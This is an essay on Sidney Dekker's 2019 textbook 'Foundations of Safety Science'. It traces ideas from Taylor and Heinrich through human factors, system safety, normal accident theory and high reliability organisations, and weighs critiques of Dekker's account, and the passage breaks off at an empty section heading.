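# Sidney Dekker's "Foundations of Safety Science" (2019): its history of safety ideas and his place in it

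## What kind of book is it, and what does it argue?

*Foundations of Safety Science* (2019) is a textbook on the history of ideas about why accidents happen and how to prevent them. Its main author, Sidney Dekker, is a psychologist who, when the book came out, was a professor at Griffith University in Brisbane, where he ran the Safety Science Innovation Lab. He was already a professor when he trained on the Boeing 737, which he then flew part-time for an airline from Copenhagen. He also helped to build some of the schools of thought the book describes.

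The book has 446 pages, with eleven chapters and a short postscript. Each chapter title includes a decade (two in one case) and the words "and onward". Early chapters cover Frederick Taylor's search for the one best way to do each job (1910s), the theory that some workers are prone to accidents (1920s), the insurance man H.W. Heinrich's campaign against unsafe acts (1930s), and human factors, the field that fits tools and tasks to people (1940s). Later chapters deal with disasters that build up unnoticed inside organisations (1970s), with James Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which an accident happens when holes line up in several layers of defence (1990s), and with safety culture (2000s). Heinrich, human factors and safety culture get the most room, at about fifty pages each, while accident-proneness gets 24.

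Dekker wrote four chapters with co-authors. Drew Rae co-wrote chapter 1, on the field's beginnings, and chapter 6, on system safety, the engineering practice of finding hazards and designing them out before anyone uses a system. Verena Schochlow co-wrote chapter 8, on two rival theories of accidents in complex organisations. Johan Bergström co-wrote chapter 11, on resilience engineering, which studies how people and organisations adapt to surprise.

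It is a textbook, and each chapter opens with key points and ends with study questions. According to the reviewer Peter Bateman, Dekker wrote it to teach safety practitioners where their methods came from, so that they would be less easily taken in by people selling the next clever idea. Dekker gives a similar reason in the Australian Institute of Health and Safety's *Global Concept* (2019), his twelve-page summary of the book for working safety professionals. He blames knee-jerk reactions and "flavour of the month" strategies on the lack of any coherent account of the theories behind the field.

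Rae and Dekker define safety science as "the interdisciplinary study of accidents and accident prevention". In their account, social scientists describe how a society makes sense of accidents, and psychologists describe how individuals and teams behave before and after one. Population health researchers describe the trends, physical scientists how things burn or collapse, and engineers the practices that make harm less likely. The definition specifies a subject but no method, which seems right for a field Dekker himself describes as unsettled. In 2012 he wrote that safety "resists simple definition", and in the 2019 summary he cites other researchers who call safety science messy and without a uniform paradigm. Because the field has no common theory, he teaches its theories in succession.

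Two terms from the field come up constantly in that story. The sharp end means the people who do the hazardous work directly, such as pilots, nurses and maintenance technicians. The blunt end means the managers, designers and regulators who shape that work from a distance. Much of Dekker's book is about which of the two needs to change to make work safer. *Right Flight* (Darby, 2014), a review of a book by the safety theorist Erik Hollnagel, gives Hollnagel's explanation of why the distance matters. People at the blunt end see the work from outside, after a delay, and through data filtered by several layers of the organisation. They can therefore go on believing that the job matches its written description long after everyone at the sharp end knows that it doesn't.

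### From acts of God to factory inspectors

Chapter 1 is about how accidents became something people could study. Rae and Dekker start by linking how people explain accidents to how they respond. People who saw an accident as divine punishment repented and prayed. Those who blamed chance needed insurance, and those who saw an engineering failure looked for an engineered solution. Every later theory in the book also implies a way to respond to accidents.

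Their example of the older view is a boy of seven or eight who drowned in a London pond in 1615 while swimming with friends. The official ruling was a "Visitation of God". They find signs of a different view a few decades later in the Bills of Mortality, London's published lists of deaths. For 1647 the Bills recorded more than 13,000 premature deaths, most of them from epidemic diseases such as smallpox, measles and plague. The Bills listed 27 deaths from "accidents", 47 drownings and 3 burnings, which together made up well under one death in a hundred.

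In 1662 John Graunt, an amateur demographer, published his observations on the Bills of Mortality. He noticed that epidemic deaths came in bursts, while accidental deaths, like murders and suicides, stayed at roughly the same number from year to year. A steady number of deaths must have a cause that is present every year. Graunt, though devout, found that cause in ordinary work, where people fell from scaffolds or were run over by carts, and wrote that such deaths depend on "the casual trade, and employment of men".

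The reasoning can explain why the total stays steady, but not why one man fell from the scaffold while the man beside him did not. The total is enough for an insurer, but not for anyone who wants to prevent the next fall.

Rae and Dekker decline to give safety science a starting date, because both ways of thinking are very old. Five of the 282 laws of Hammurabi, from Babylon around 1754 BCE, deal with shoddy building, and one of them condemns a builder to death if his house collapses and kills its owner. In the book of Exodus, the owner of a bull that gores someone goes free unless the bull was known to gore and the owner had ignored a warning, which is a recognisable test for negligence. Much later, Francis Bacon and René Descartes disagreed about how to get knowledge (Bacon trusted observation, Descartes strict reasoning) but shared the aim of understanding nature in order to control it.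 In Rae and Dekker's account, the human explanation gained ground slowly, with reversals, and the pace picked up towards the end of the nineteenth century.

By the nineteenth century the deaths that worried politicians came from mines, factories, railways and steamships. Governments set up inspectorates and investigating bodies. Employers and workers formed standards bodies and professional associations, and some states required employers to pay into private insurance schemes for injured workers. According to Rae and Dekker, these changes gave governments the right to make and enforce safety rules, and gave workers a right to compensation if not to protection.

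The legal history in *Safety III* (2020), by the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, shows more clearly how much the insurance mattered. Before compensation laws, she explains, an injured American worker had to sue, and lost if he had contributed to the accident in any way, if a fellow worker had, or if he had known of the danger when he took the job. Managers ran most of the investigations and found the workers responsible. Then states began to pass laws that made employers pay for injuries regardless of fault. A court struck down New York's as unconstitutional, but Wisconsin's, passed in 1911, survived. Once managers had to pay either way, they put effort into prevention, and Leveson dates the organised industrial safety movement from that point.

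Rae and Dekker argue that the new belief that accidents could be prevented laid the basis for the new institutions. Leveson's history makes the order less clear for the United States. Engineers had been patenting machine guards there since the 1860s, so the belief existed well before most employers acted on it.

### The pattern in the postscript

Dekker makes his general argument in a postscript of about six pages, and lays it out in steps in his summary for the Australian Institute of Health and Safety. A new school of safety thinking nearly always begins by looking beyond the worker to the tools, the task, the technology or the organisation. The idea then turns into programmes and techniques, and a profession grows up to deliver them: time-and-motion researchers, behavioural safety consultants, system safety experts. By the time the programme reaches the workplace, it mostly amounts to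 asking workers to try a little harder. His most recent example is resilience engineering. Its founders wanted to build the ability to adapt into whole systems, but others have since used it to fault workers for not being resilient enough.

This claim is about what happens to theories in use, so it can be true even if none of the theories is false, and evidence about the theories can't settle it. Testing it would require knowing what companies and consultants did in each theory's name, and how often. The summary deliberately leaves out detailed references and offers illustrations but no counts. Dekker accordingly hedges the claim with "almost every" and "almost invariably".

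The "almost" covers at least one definite exception, system safety. Dekker lists ten approaches that began with the system, then goes through them again to show how they came back to the individual, but the second list has only nine entries and leaves out system safety. He gives no reason. One possible reason is that system safety engineers do most of their work before a system has any operators to blame. If so, the pattern may hold mainly for ideas that managers apply to an existing workforce.

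*Employees* (Dekker, 2014), an article for safety professionals, contains an earlier version of the theme. In it he wrote that the twentieth century had been "of two minds" about people, seeing them either as a problem to control or as a solution to harness. The turning point was the Second World War, when engineers found that even skilled pilots misused badly designed cockpit controls and began to change the cockpits. Dekker already thought the matter unsettled in 2014, because he saw bureaucratic rules turning people back into a problem to control. The 2019 book adds that the swing between these two views happens inside each school, including the ones he admires.

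Dekker's proposed solution is to see "people in systems, rather than people versus systems". A system makes some actions possible and rules out others, but it still leaves people with choices, such as whether to launch, switch to open surgery, or continue an approach to the runway. No redesign removes those choices entirely, so an analysis has to include both the people who make them and the system that shapes them. He concludes that safety science will always be, in an important sense, a social science. This is sensible but limited, because it is more an attitude than a method, and it gives a manager little help in deciding whether to spend next year's money on training or new equipment.

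### Other ways to divide the history

Many safety researchers divide this history into three ages, a more common approach than dividing it by decade. *Debates and politics in safety science* (Haavik, 2021) gives the standard version: an age of technology, then one of human factors, then one of organisations, whose themes are safety culture and safety management systems. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) summarises the same sequence in one sentence about the second half of the twentieth century.

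Hollnagel's dates, as Darby reports them, differ greatly from Dekker's. Hollnagel's age of technology begins with the Industrial Revolution and lasts until 28 March 1979, the day of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The age of human factors then lasts "barely a decade", until disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the explosion at Chernobyl, both in 1986, turn attention to organisations. Dekker puts human factors in the 1940s, more than thirty years earlier. Both dates are defensible, because Dekker dates a school from when researchers developed its ideas, and Hollnagel dates an age from when a disaster forced industry to take notice. But Hollnagel's dating is imprecise even by that standard, because one of the accidents said to have ended the age of human factors, the collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife, happened in 1977, two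 years before that age began.

The Australian radiation safety regulator, ARPANSA, extends the scheme in *Safety management practices have changed significantly over time*. It adds a fourth, "holistic" age after the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 and recommends its own approach as the one that belongs to that age. Dividing history into ages tends to make the latest age look like the goal of the earlier ones. Dekker's division into decades is less prone to this, since under his pattern the newest school is as likely to go wrong as the oldest.

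The words "and onward" also help. Hollnagel and colleagues point out that when hospitals took up patient safety in earnest around 2000, they borrowed simple chain-of-events models such as Heinrich's row of falling dominoes, which dates from 1931. Dekker's chapter on the 1930s can include this later borrowing, which would be hard to fit into an account where each age gives way to the next.

Swuste, Groeneweg, Guldenmund and four colleagues (2022) divide the history a third way in *From Safety to Safety Science*, which covers 150 years and draws on more than 2,500 articles. Their periods are mostly about twenty years long, and within them they treat countries separately, chiefly Britain, the United States and the Netherlands. For the later periods they also separate ordinary workplace safety from safety in high-hazard industry, so the chapter *High-tech-high-hazard safety, culture and risk*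 covers the same years, 1990 to 2010, as the chapter before it.

Swuste and colleagues' finer divisions show overlaps that Dekker's decade-by-decade arrangement hides. Dekker assigns the 1920s to accident-proneness. In *Accident proneness, safety by inspection*, their chapter on 1910 to 1930, Swuste and colleagues describe that theory as the "individual hypothesis", alongside an "environmental hypothesis" that researchers were also arguing for in print at the time. Researchers were therefore already divided over person and system within a single decade. Heinrich also appears in their account in the late 1920s, before the decade that Dekker assigns to him.

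Dekker does not keep strictly to his own boundaries either. The book places the Swiss cheese model in the 1990s and gives man-made disasters their own chapter. His summary from the same year places Swiss cheese in "the 1980s and 90s" and puts man-made disasters under the same heading as the two theories from chapter 8. The decades are best read as labels for when an idea became prominent.

Leveson argues that workplace safety, which deals with injuries to people on the job, and product or system safety, which deals with the dangers of engineered things, separated around the 1930s and have had little contact since. She is criticizing Hollnagel, whom she accuses of treating the two as one field, but her point also applies to any history that runs straight from Heinrich's factory workers to the missile engineers of the 1950s, however accurate its dates. A reader who goes through Dekker's chapters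 in order could easily conclude that system safety replaced Heinrich's approach, which by Leveson's account the engineers never used.

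## How does the book tell the story from blaming workers to redesigning work?

Chapters 2 to 6 cover the 1910s to the 1960s, when the leading advice to managers changed from choosing and controlling workers to redesigning the equipment they use. The change was uneven. Dekker finds some interest in the design of work even in the earliest theories, and Heinrich moved the other way during his career, from machine guards towards workers' behaviour.

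### One best method

Frederick Taylor, an American engineer, timed workers at each step of a job, and Frank and Lillian Gilbreth studied their movements. They used these studies to work out the most efficient way to do a task, and every worker then had to do it that way. Managers planned the work and solved problems, while workers carried out instructions. The main aim was efficiency, but following the method was also meant to make work safe, so an accident suggested that somebody had departed from it.

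Dekker thinks this habit of mind survives in safety management. A manager in Taylor's tradition sees a departure from procedure as a "violation" and responds by punishing the worker, reminding them of the rule, or having someone else rewrite it. Dekker points out that workers also depart from procedures because they have to adapt when the job differs from what the planners imagined. Suppose a nurse skips a double-check because the only colleague on the ward is busy with an emergency. A manager who sees this as an adaptation will look at staffing instead of disciplining the nurse. Dekker adds that strict compliance can blind people to new situations and make them resent their loss of discretion.

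Taylor started with the system, because he thought it useless to urge people to work harder while their tasks and tools were badly organised. But his scheme depended on workers who would submit to it completely, the kind he called a "high-class man", and Dekker sees this as the return to the individual. In the summary for the Australian Institute of Health and Safety, he adds that such work was so mind-numbing that Henry Ford had to "bribe" his workers with five dollars a day.

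### Accident-proneness

If some workers follow the same method as everyone else and still get hurt more often, the workers themselves might be the reason. The historian John Burnham's essay *Accident Prone* (Rorotoko, 2009) describes how psychologists noticed that a few employees had a large share of industrial accidents, and began to look for accident-prone people whom employers could move.

Luck alone can give a minority of workers most of the accidents, so this pattern doesn't by itself show that some workers are more accident-prone than others. If 100 workers have 100 accidents in a year and luck alone decides who has them, about 37 workers will have none, 37 will have one, and 26 will have two or more. Those 26 will have about 63 of the accidents, even though every worker was equally likely to have one.

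Researchers therefore had to find more repeat accidents than luck would produce, and they did. The statisticians Greenwood and Yule (1920) reported that 26 of 647 women making explosive shells had three or more accidents in five weeks, when chance alone would give about eight. This excess shows that the risk was unequal, but not whether the difference lay in the women or in their machines and shifts. Dekker makes the same objection, noting that one person doing the same activity can have different results at night and by day, or in busy and quiet periods. He concludes that nobody can determine with certainty how much the individual contributes to an outcome. Certainty is a demanding standard, and a study that carefully matched people's exposure to danger might still show a modest personal contribution. Dekker does accept that differences between groups, such as young and old drivers, are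 real enough for insurers to use.

According to the theory, managers should test applicants and keep the accident-prone ones away from dangerous jobs. In a passage from chapter 3 that the publisher Taylor & Francis has put online, Dekker describes how this sustained a growing business of testing and selection well into the Second World War. Researchers never agreed whether proneness was one trait or several, and one of them, Lahy, thought better working conditions could change it. Yet in 1945 the English psychologist Farmer wrote that proneness was "no longer a theory but an established fact". Farmer conceded that nobody could predict with certainty whether a particular person would have an accident, which is what an employer choosing between applicants would want to know.

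Dekker credits the early researchers with trying systematically to match people's skills to the demands of the job. But they also drew on eugenics, the movement to improve the human population by controlling who has children, and the theory became aligned with schemes that graded people as idiots, morons and imbeciles. He considers sorting workers into fit and unfit both morally dubious and scientifically untenable.

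According to TU Delft's *Safety science 1930 1950*, the idea of accident-proneness remained popular in the United States while Europeans were giving it up, although the early studies behind it did not measure personality. Even some psychologists who focus on behaviour have since rejected it. Scott Geller writes in an extract from *Working Safe* (2017) that the focus on accident-prone people has not been effective, partly because nobody can reliably measure the trait.

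### Heinrich's dominoes and the 88 per cent

H.W. Heinrich worked for the Travelers Insurance Company from 1913 to 1956. In the United States at the time, insurers did much of the work that government inspectors did in Europe. Carsten Busch, a safety manager who has studied Heinrich's papers, says Travelers had more than 400 safety engineers, who inspected clients' plants and advised on improvements (*Revisiting Heinrich's Impact on Safety*, an interview by Safety Labs by Slice). Clients that prevented accidents could pay less for insurance.

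In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Heinrich described an injury as the last of five dominoes. The first is the worker's ancestry and social environment, which produces the second, a personal fault such as recklessness or bad temper. The third is an unsafe act or a mechanical or physical hazard, the fourth is the accident, and the fifth is the injury. Removing one domino stops the sequence, and Heinrich told managers to remove the third.

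Dekker attributes three main ideas to Heinrich and calls them false. The first is that injuries result from "linear, single causation". Heinrich's domino diagram does suggest this, but he knew it was too simple. In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, the Australian sociologist Hopkins (2023) quotes the 1941 edition of his book, where Heinrich admits that many things can break the chain: a person with faults may not act unsafely, and an unsafe act may not lead to an accident. Heinrich mentions the dominoes only once more in the book, and tells engineers to concentrate on the unsafe act, the mechanical hazard and the immediate reasons for them. That advice allows for more than one cause. Dekker's criticism therefore applies better to the diagram, which is what most people remember, than to the advice.

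Lewis DeBlois, a safety executive at DuPont who influenced Heinrich, described accidents as sequences before Heinrich did. DeBlois's sequence began with a hazard, according to TU Delft's *Safety science 1910 1930*, while Heinrich's began with the worker's family.

The second idea Dekker rejects is that unsafe acts by workers cause 88 per cent of accidents. For his book Heinrich reviewed 75,000 cases, which Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* breaks down into 12,000 from insurance records and 63,000 from plant managers. According to the trade magazine ISHN, the supervisors who filled in the reports put 73 per cent of the accidents down to "man-failure", and Heinrich then moved another 15 per cent into that category, which made 88. He put 10 per cent down to unsafe machines and classed the last 2 per cent as unavoidable.

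Supervisors had an interest in blaming the worker, since otherwise they would often have had to blame themselves. James Howe, a former safety official of the United Auto Workers, told Safety+Health that Heinrich was probably "accurately reporting bad data". Better reports would not have fixed the figure, because the three percentages add up to 100 only if each accident has one cause. When a tired worker puts a hand into an unguarded press, the missing guard and the worker's movement are both causes, and anyone who assigns the accident to one of them is deciding where to look for a remedy.

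### From machine guards to behaviour-based safety

By Dekker's account, Heinrich mainly stressed improving physical conditions and safeguards early in his career. Later he stressed eliminating unsafe acts, and wanted workplaces to tolerate none, however small. His emphasis changed more than his beliefs, since the 88 per cent figure was already in his 1931 book. Dekker thinks the later ideas had much more influence.

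Their main successor is behaviour-based safety, a family of programmes that try to prevent injuries by observing and changing what workers do. If 88 per cent of accidents start with an unsafe act, watching for unsafe acts is an obvious way to spend a safety budget. Fred Manuele, a safety consultant and one of Heinrich's most persistent critics, thinks the 88-10-2 split has done more harm than anything else in Heinrich's work, because it directs prevention at workers rather than the operating system. In *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011), he treats it as one of the myths that safety professionals need to dislodge.

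Bruce Main, an engineer interviewed by Safety+Health, gives an example of what observers can miss. A worker may be unable to clear a machine without defeating its interlock, the device that stops the machine while someone is inside. An observer who records only the unsafe act will recommend coaching, but the next worker will face the same choice until somebody changes the design. Dekker adds that the programmes can deteriorate into punishment, with workers arbitrarily fired for "safety violations" when a site misses its injury targets.

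### The injury ratio

The third idea on Dekker's list is a fixed ratio. Heinrich wrote that of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. People usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Frank Bird, another insurance man, later analysed 1,753,498 accidents and drew a four-layer pyramid, with one serious injury above layers of 10, 30 and 600 lesser events. The medical guideline *Quality indicators for ICU* repeats his accident count.

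Many managers concluded that if they reduced minor injuries, major ones would fall in proportion. A site might have 290 minor and 10 major injuries a year, which is Heinrich's ratio of 29 to 1. If the company buys better gloves and prevents 200 hand cuts, 90 minor injuries remain, and by the ratio there should be about 3 major ones. But if the major injuries come from falls and vehicles, the gloves don't prevent them. There are still 10, and the ratio is now 9 to 1. The manager can report that total injuries fell by two thirds, but workers are as likely to die as before.

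Michael Taubitz, a former safety director at General Motors, noticed with his colleagues in the late 1980s that the exposures killing people had nothing to do with the sprains and strains in the injury reports. He told Safety+Health that senior managers' faith in the triangle was a "huge barrier" to getting them to accept this.

Nobody can check Heinrich's original ratio because his files no longer exist, but later researchers have tested the idea on other data. Yorio and Moore, in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018), found that earlier studies disagreed. Some found that minor and severe events had the same causes, while others found different causes. A healthcare study found no fixed ratio between minor and severe events, but several studies elsewhere found a proportional relationship.

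The same two researchers then led a further analysis of their mining data, *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020). They used US government records of 27,466 mines from 2000 to 2012 to see whether lesser events at a mine in one year predicted a fatal accident there in the next. They calculated this with and without adjusting for hours worked, because a big mine will have more events of every kind, including deaths.

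| One more of these events in a year | Chance of a fatal accident the next year | The same, allowing for hours worked |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 times as high | 1.37 times as high |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 times | 1.01 times (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 times | 1.01 times (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 times | 1.02 times |

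Much of the apparent warning therefore comes from the size of the mine. Moore and colleagues caution that the adjustment may hide some real effect, since more hours worked also lead to more lesser injuries, so they treat the two columns as upper and lower limits. They conclude that the triangle exists but depends on how one defines severity. It was clear when they grouped mines by total working days lost to injury. After adjustment for hours worked, mines that had lost more than 100 days were 2.69 times as likely to have a fatal accident the next year as mines that had lost none, while mines that had lost 16 or fewer were no more likely.

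Events without any injury kept some predictive value when ordinary injuries lost theirs, probably because the near misses that mines must report by law are events such as roof falls, fires and explosions. Roof falls alone made up 73 per cent of them. Most of the minor injuries were of a different kind. Handling materials caused about a third of them but was not among the ten most common causes of death. Powered haulage was the most common cause of death, at 29 per cent.

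*Factors Associated with Fatal Occupational Accidents among Mexican Workers* reports a similar contrast. Transport was involved in 40.3 per cent of deaths, but in 8.7 per cent of injuries with temporary disability and 4.6 per cent of those without disability. Yet failing to secure something or take a precaution was the most common unsafe act at all three levels of severity. Whether minor and fatal accidents share causes therefore depends partly on how broadly one describes a cause.

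National figures for Britain resemble those from the site with the gloves. *The efficacy of industrial safety science constructs* (2019), an opinion piece by the safety consultant Cooper, compares official injury counts from 1986 to 2018. Temporary disabilities fell by about 66 per cent, while deaths and serious injuries stayed at around 24,000 a year. Reporting rules changed in 1996 and 2012, so the size of the gap between the two trends is uncertain, but the figures are hard to reconcile with a constant ratio of temporary disabilities to deaths and serious injuries.

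On this evidence, Dekker is right that there is no fixed ratio. But lesser events can still give warning, as a roof fall that misses everyone does. A manager has to know which lesser events could have killed someone, and the total count doesn't show that.

### Was Dekker fair to Heinrich?

Dekker writes that all three ideas "have repeatedly been proven false". *Heinrich's Local Rationality* (Busch, 2019), a master's thesis at Lund University, examines how "new view" authors write about Heinrich. These authors treat human error as a sign of trouble in the system, and when they investigate an accident, they ask why a worker's actions made sense at the time. Busch found that they rarely ask the same about Heinrich. They mostly take a position and argue from it, sometimes with claims that Heinrich's texts don't support. Busch suggests they treat him this way because a new movement needed a villain.

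The thesis appeared in May 2019, a month after Dekker's book, and covers the wider literature, chiefly work by Hollnagel, Dekker and Todd Conklin. It does not assess the book's chapter about Heinrich.

In the interview with Safety Labs by Slice, Busch says Heinrich wrote mainly for top managers, for whom safety was a new burden, so he gave them direct causes and memorable numbers they could act on. Busch adds that Heinrich used the ratio to get a message across and never presented it as a universal law. By "scientific", Heinrich seems to have meant working from facts, and the word also helped to sell books when Taylor's scientific management was fashionable.

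This weakens the charge that Heinrich simply blamed workers, though it doesn't make the 88 per cent figure accurate, and Busch agrees that the data were biased. In one of his ten axioms, Heinrich made management responsible for preventing accidents because managers have the best opportunity to do so, and in a paper on the 88-10-2 split he described people as the remedy. But Busch also found wartime articles in which Heinrich more or less equated having an accident with sabotage. Dekker's description of a career that moved from safeguards to behaviour fits this mixed record fairly well. His summary also credits Heinrich with seeking remedies "upstream", in the design of work, but the flat verdict on the three ideas leaves out most of this record.

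### Changing the cockpit

Psychologists who specialised in sorting people had assumed that differences between individuals mattered most. In Dekker's account, the engineering psychologists of the 1940s, who founded human factors, thought these differences mattered less than having equipment that would tolerate anybody's mistakes. They traced the problems of the person at the controls to tools and technology. A history from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society defines their subject as "the science of human behavior in the operation of systems".

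A well-known study from just after the war shows the shift from blaming workers to redesigning work. Paul Fitts and Richard Jones (1947), psychologists working for the US Army Air Forces, analysed 460 accounts of errors that pilots had made with aircraft controls. In about half of them, the pilot had confused one control with another, such as the flap lever with the landing gear lever. Retraining or dismissing one pilot would leave the next with the same confusing controls. Separating the levers, or giving their knobs different shapes, makes the error less likely for every pilot. The accounts came from people who had lived to give them, so the study can't show how often such errors happened or how many were fatal, but it could still identify which controls pilots mixed up.

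Human factors also changed as a science. Its early researchers mostly studied individuals doing laboratory tasks, and treated the mind as an information processor. A few decades later, some of them took the study of thinking "into the wild", as Dekker puts it, to see how people make sense of a situation together while using real and dangerous technology. Edwin Hutchins's *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) describes how a navigation team on a US Navy ship worked out its position without any one member doing the whole calculation. Cognitive systems engineering grew out of this work. For designers, it means that a control panel can suit each operator and still fail the crew if it keeps one member from seeing what another is doing.

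Dekker illustrates the return to blaming individuals with the phrase "loss of situation awareness", which means that someone lost track of what was going on. He objects that accident reports now use it to blame even dead crews. A reader learns from the phrase only that the crew did not know something that investigators learned later. A human factors specialist of the 1940s would have asked why the instruments had not made that information clear.

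### Safety before first use

Cockpit designers could learn from errors that pilots had already made. Aircraft builders had long worked the same way, in what engineers called "fly-fix-fly": they flew the machine, repaired whatever caused a crash, and flew again. *The History of System Safety* explains that this approach became unacceptable for nuclear weapons and space travel, which had to be safe the first time. System safety developed in response, and by the 1960s it had its own US military standard.

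For a system safety engineer, an accident begins with a hazard that somebody could have found in the design. Dekker describes how engineers model the system during development, analyse the draft designs, and then analyse the final design to demonstrate that it is safe and to guide its later operation. They look for implementation errors, where the builders failed to produce what the specification called for, and requirements errors, where the specification itself was wrong. Suppose an aircraft's brakes are specified to work only when both main wheels press on the runway, so that nobody can apply them in the air. The brakes could pass every test against that specification, and the aircraft would still be dangerous if it had to land on one wheel in a crosswind.

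Under this approach, managers should pay for safety early and settle conflicts between safety and other goals during design. But engineers can remove only the hazards they foresee. As systems grow more complex, particularly when designers add software to older equipment, the possible paths to failure become too many to list. Dekker reports that the emphasis is therefore shifting from proving that a system cannot fail to making sure that it can cope with surprises. That is harder to demonstrate before first use, because engineers cannot test a response to an event they have not thought of.

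Dekker's summary also overlooks medicine when it says that there was almost no theorising or practical work on safety outside engineering in this period. According to TU Delft, Gordon proposed in 1949 that researchers study accidents as they would an epidemic, by looking at how victims and their surroundings interact, and Haddon developed the approach in 1963.

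## What does it say about accidents in complex organisations?

By the 1980s some social scientists doubted that engineers could always find the hazards in a system before anyone used it. They began to study the organisations that ran nuclear plants, warships and air traffic control. Chapters 8 to 10 of Dekker's book cover two rival theories about whether such organisations can avoid disaster, then the Swiss cheese model, and then safety culture.

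### Perrow's dilemma

The sociologist Charles Perrow started from the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed. Cooling water was escaping, but another instrument suggested that the reactor had too much, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow's verdict that "the system caused the accident, not the operators."

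In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow traced such accidents to two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means that its parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't readily see. Tight coupling means that one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack for anyone to stop and think. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because people have time to sort out an unexpected clash between departments. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, because released water can't be called back but its path is predictable. In a system with both properties, small failures can combine and spread before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow called the result a normal accident because it follows from the system's structure, however rarely it happens.

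Perrow thought that managers of a complex, tightly coupled system face a dilemma. Complexity calls for decentralised control, because no rulebook covers odd combinations of failures, and the people closest to them need the freedom to investigate and improvise. Tight coupling calls for centralised control, because there is no time to improvise and one operator's fix can upset another part of the plant within seconds. Everyone therefore has to follow responses worked out in advance. Operators can't do both, and he concluded that society should give up some technologies, including nuclear power. Dekker accordingly treats the system itself, and the politics that allow it to operate, as the theory's target.

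Perrow placed industries on a chart according to their complexity and coupling. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that the chart is a poor guide to accident rates. Nuclear weapons and aircraft are in its most dangerous corner, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airlines have very few crashes. Mining ranks fairly low, though it has always been dangerous. Perrow admitted that he might have judged some industries' complexity and coupling partly by how often they had accidents, which would make the argument circular.

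Leveson and colleagues also point out that engineers choose how tightly to couple a system. Air traffic control divides the sky into separate sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. This choice limits Perrow's conclusion more than the accident rates do, because it means his dilemma applies only to particular designs. An engineer can sometimes avoid it by adding slack, though this usually makes the system less efficient.

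### Organisations that could fail but rarely do

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, asked instead why some organisations had avoided disasters they could easily have had. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that they studied the US Navy's largest aircraft carriers, the American air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California.

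On the carriers, the researchers saw crew members watching one another's work under a "buddy system". Crews had twenty different communication devices, from radios to sound-powered phones. People who reported errors tended to get credit for it. Rank governed routine work, but when the pace rose, whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions. The researchers called this "nested authority", according to *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience* (Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods, 2022), which draws partly on chapter 8 of the 2019 book. It looks like an answer to Perrow, since the same crew can switch between centralised and decentralised control from one hour to the next.

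It is only a partial answer. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can abort a landing, but Leveson and colleagues note that this freedom applies only to aborting. Sending an aircraft round again is almost always safe over an empty sea. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing can come close to another aircraft taking off from a crossing runway, and this has happened. Local discretion worked on the carriers because a local decision could disturb little nearby, unlike in the plants Perrow was worried about.

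The research also has a selection problem. The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records and looked for what they had in common, but organisations with bad records may also have cross-checks and plenty of phones. Roberts concedes that most work in the field still chooses its cases this way. La Porte himself thought the features might be necessary but not sufficient. Conditions were also favourable, since a navy at peace can postpone flying in bad weather with little loss, while a chemical company loses money when it stops production.

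The psychologist Karl Weick, with Kathleen Sutcliffe, developed these observations into a theory of "mindfulness", an organisation's capacity to notice small signs of trouble and act on them. They described five habits: treating near misses as warnings, distrusting simple explanations, keeping track of the whole operation as it unfolds, preparing to recover from surprises, and letting expertise outrank seniority when it matters.

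Dekker thinks this is how high reliability research came back to the individual. If mindful people catch trouble early, an accident must mean somebody missed it and should have paid attention sooner. If an operator overlooks one alarm among two hundred in an hour, an investigator looking for mindfulness may call this a lapse, where Perrow would have asked why the plant produced two hundred alarms. Dekker's criticism is fair about how people can use the idea of mindfulness, but less fair about the idea itself, since Weick and Sutcliffe were describing something people achieve together. Dekker and colleagues present the same five habits in 2022 without repeating the criticism.

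Perrow's theory fits the postscript's pattern poorly. In the Australian Institute of Health and Safety summary, Dekker gives no example of its supporters coming to blame individuals. He says only that high reliability research "counterbalanced" it, and a rival school's interest in people hardly shows that Perrow's school changed its view.

### Sagan's test

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on the history of American nuclear weapons. This was a hard case for Perrow's theory, because the military had handled thousands of weapons for decades without an accidental detonation or war. The records should show safeguards that worked if the high reliability researchers were right, or dangerous interactions that nobody had foreseen, and some luck in how they ended, if Perrow was.

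Sagan found many such interactions. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at Volk Field in Wisconsin turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. They were already moving when an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. In 1968 a bomber carrying hydrogen bombs crashed near the early-warning radar station at Thule, Greenland. It was patrolling as a backup, to confirm whether the station had come under attack, but its crash could have destroyed the station and made an accident look like war.

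Sagan concluded that the history fitted normal accident theory better. Leveson and colleagues think the same near misses could be read as evidence of luck or of a robust defence. The near misses are not quite neutral evidence, because an alarm that gives the wrong order is a safeguard that its designers had misjudged. But Perrow claimed that an accident is inevitable in the long run without saying when, so neither quiet years nor near misses, however many there are, could settle whether he was right.

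### Reliable but unsafe

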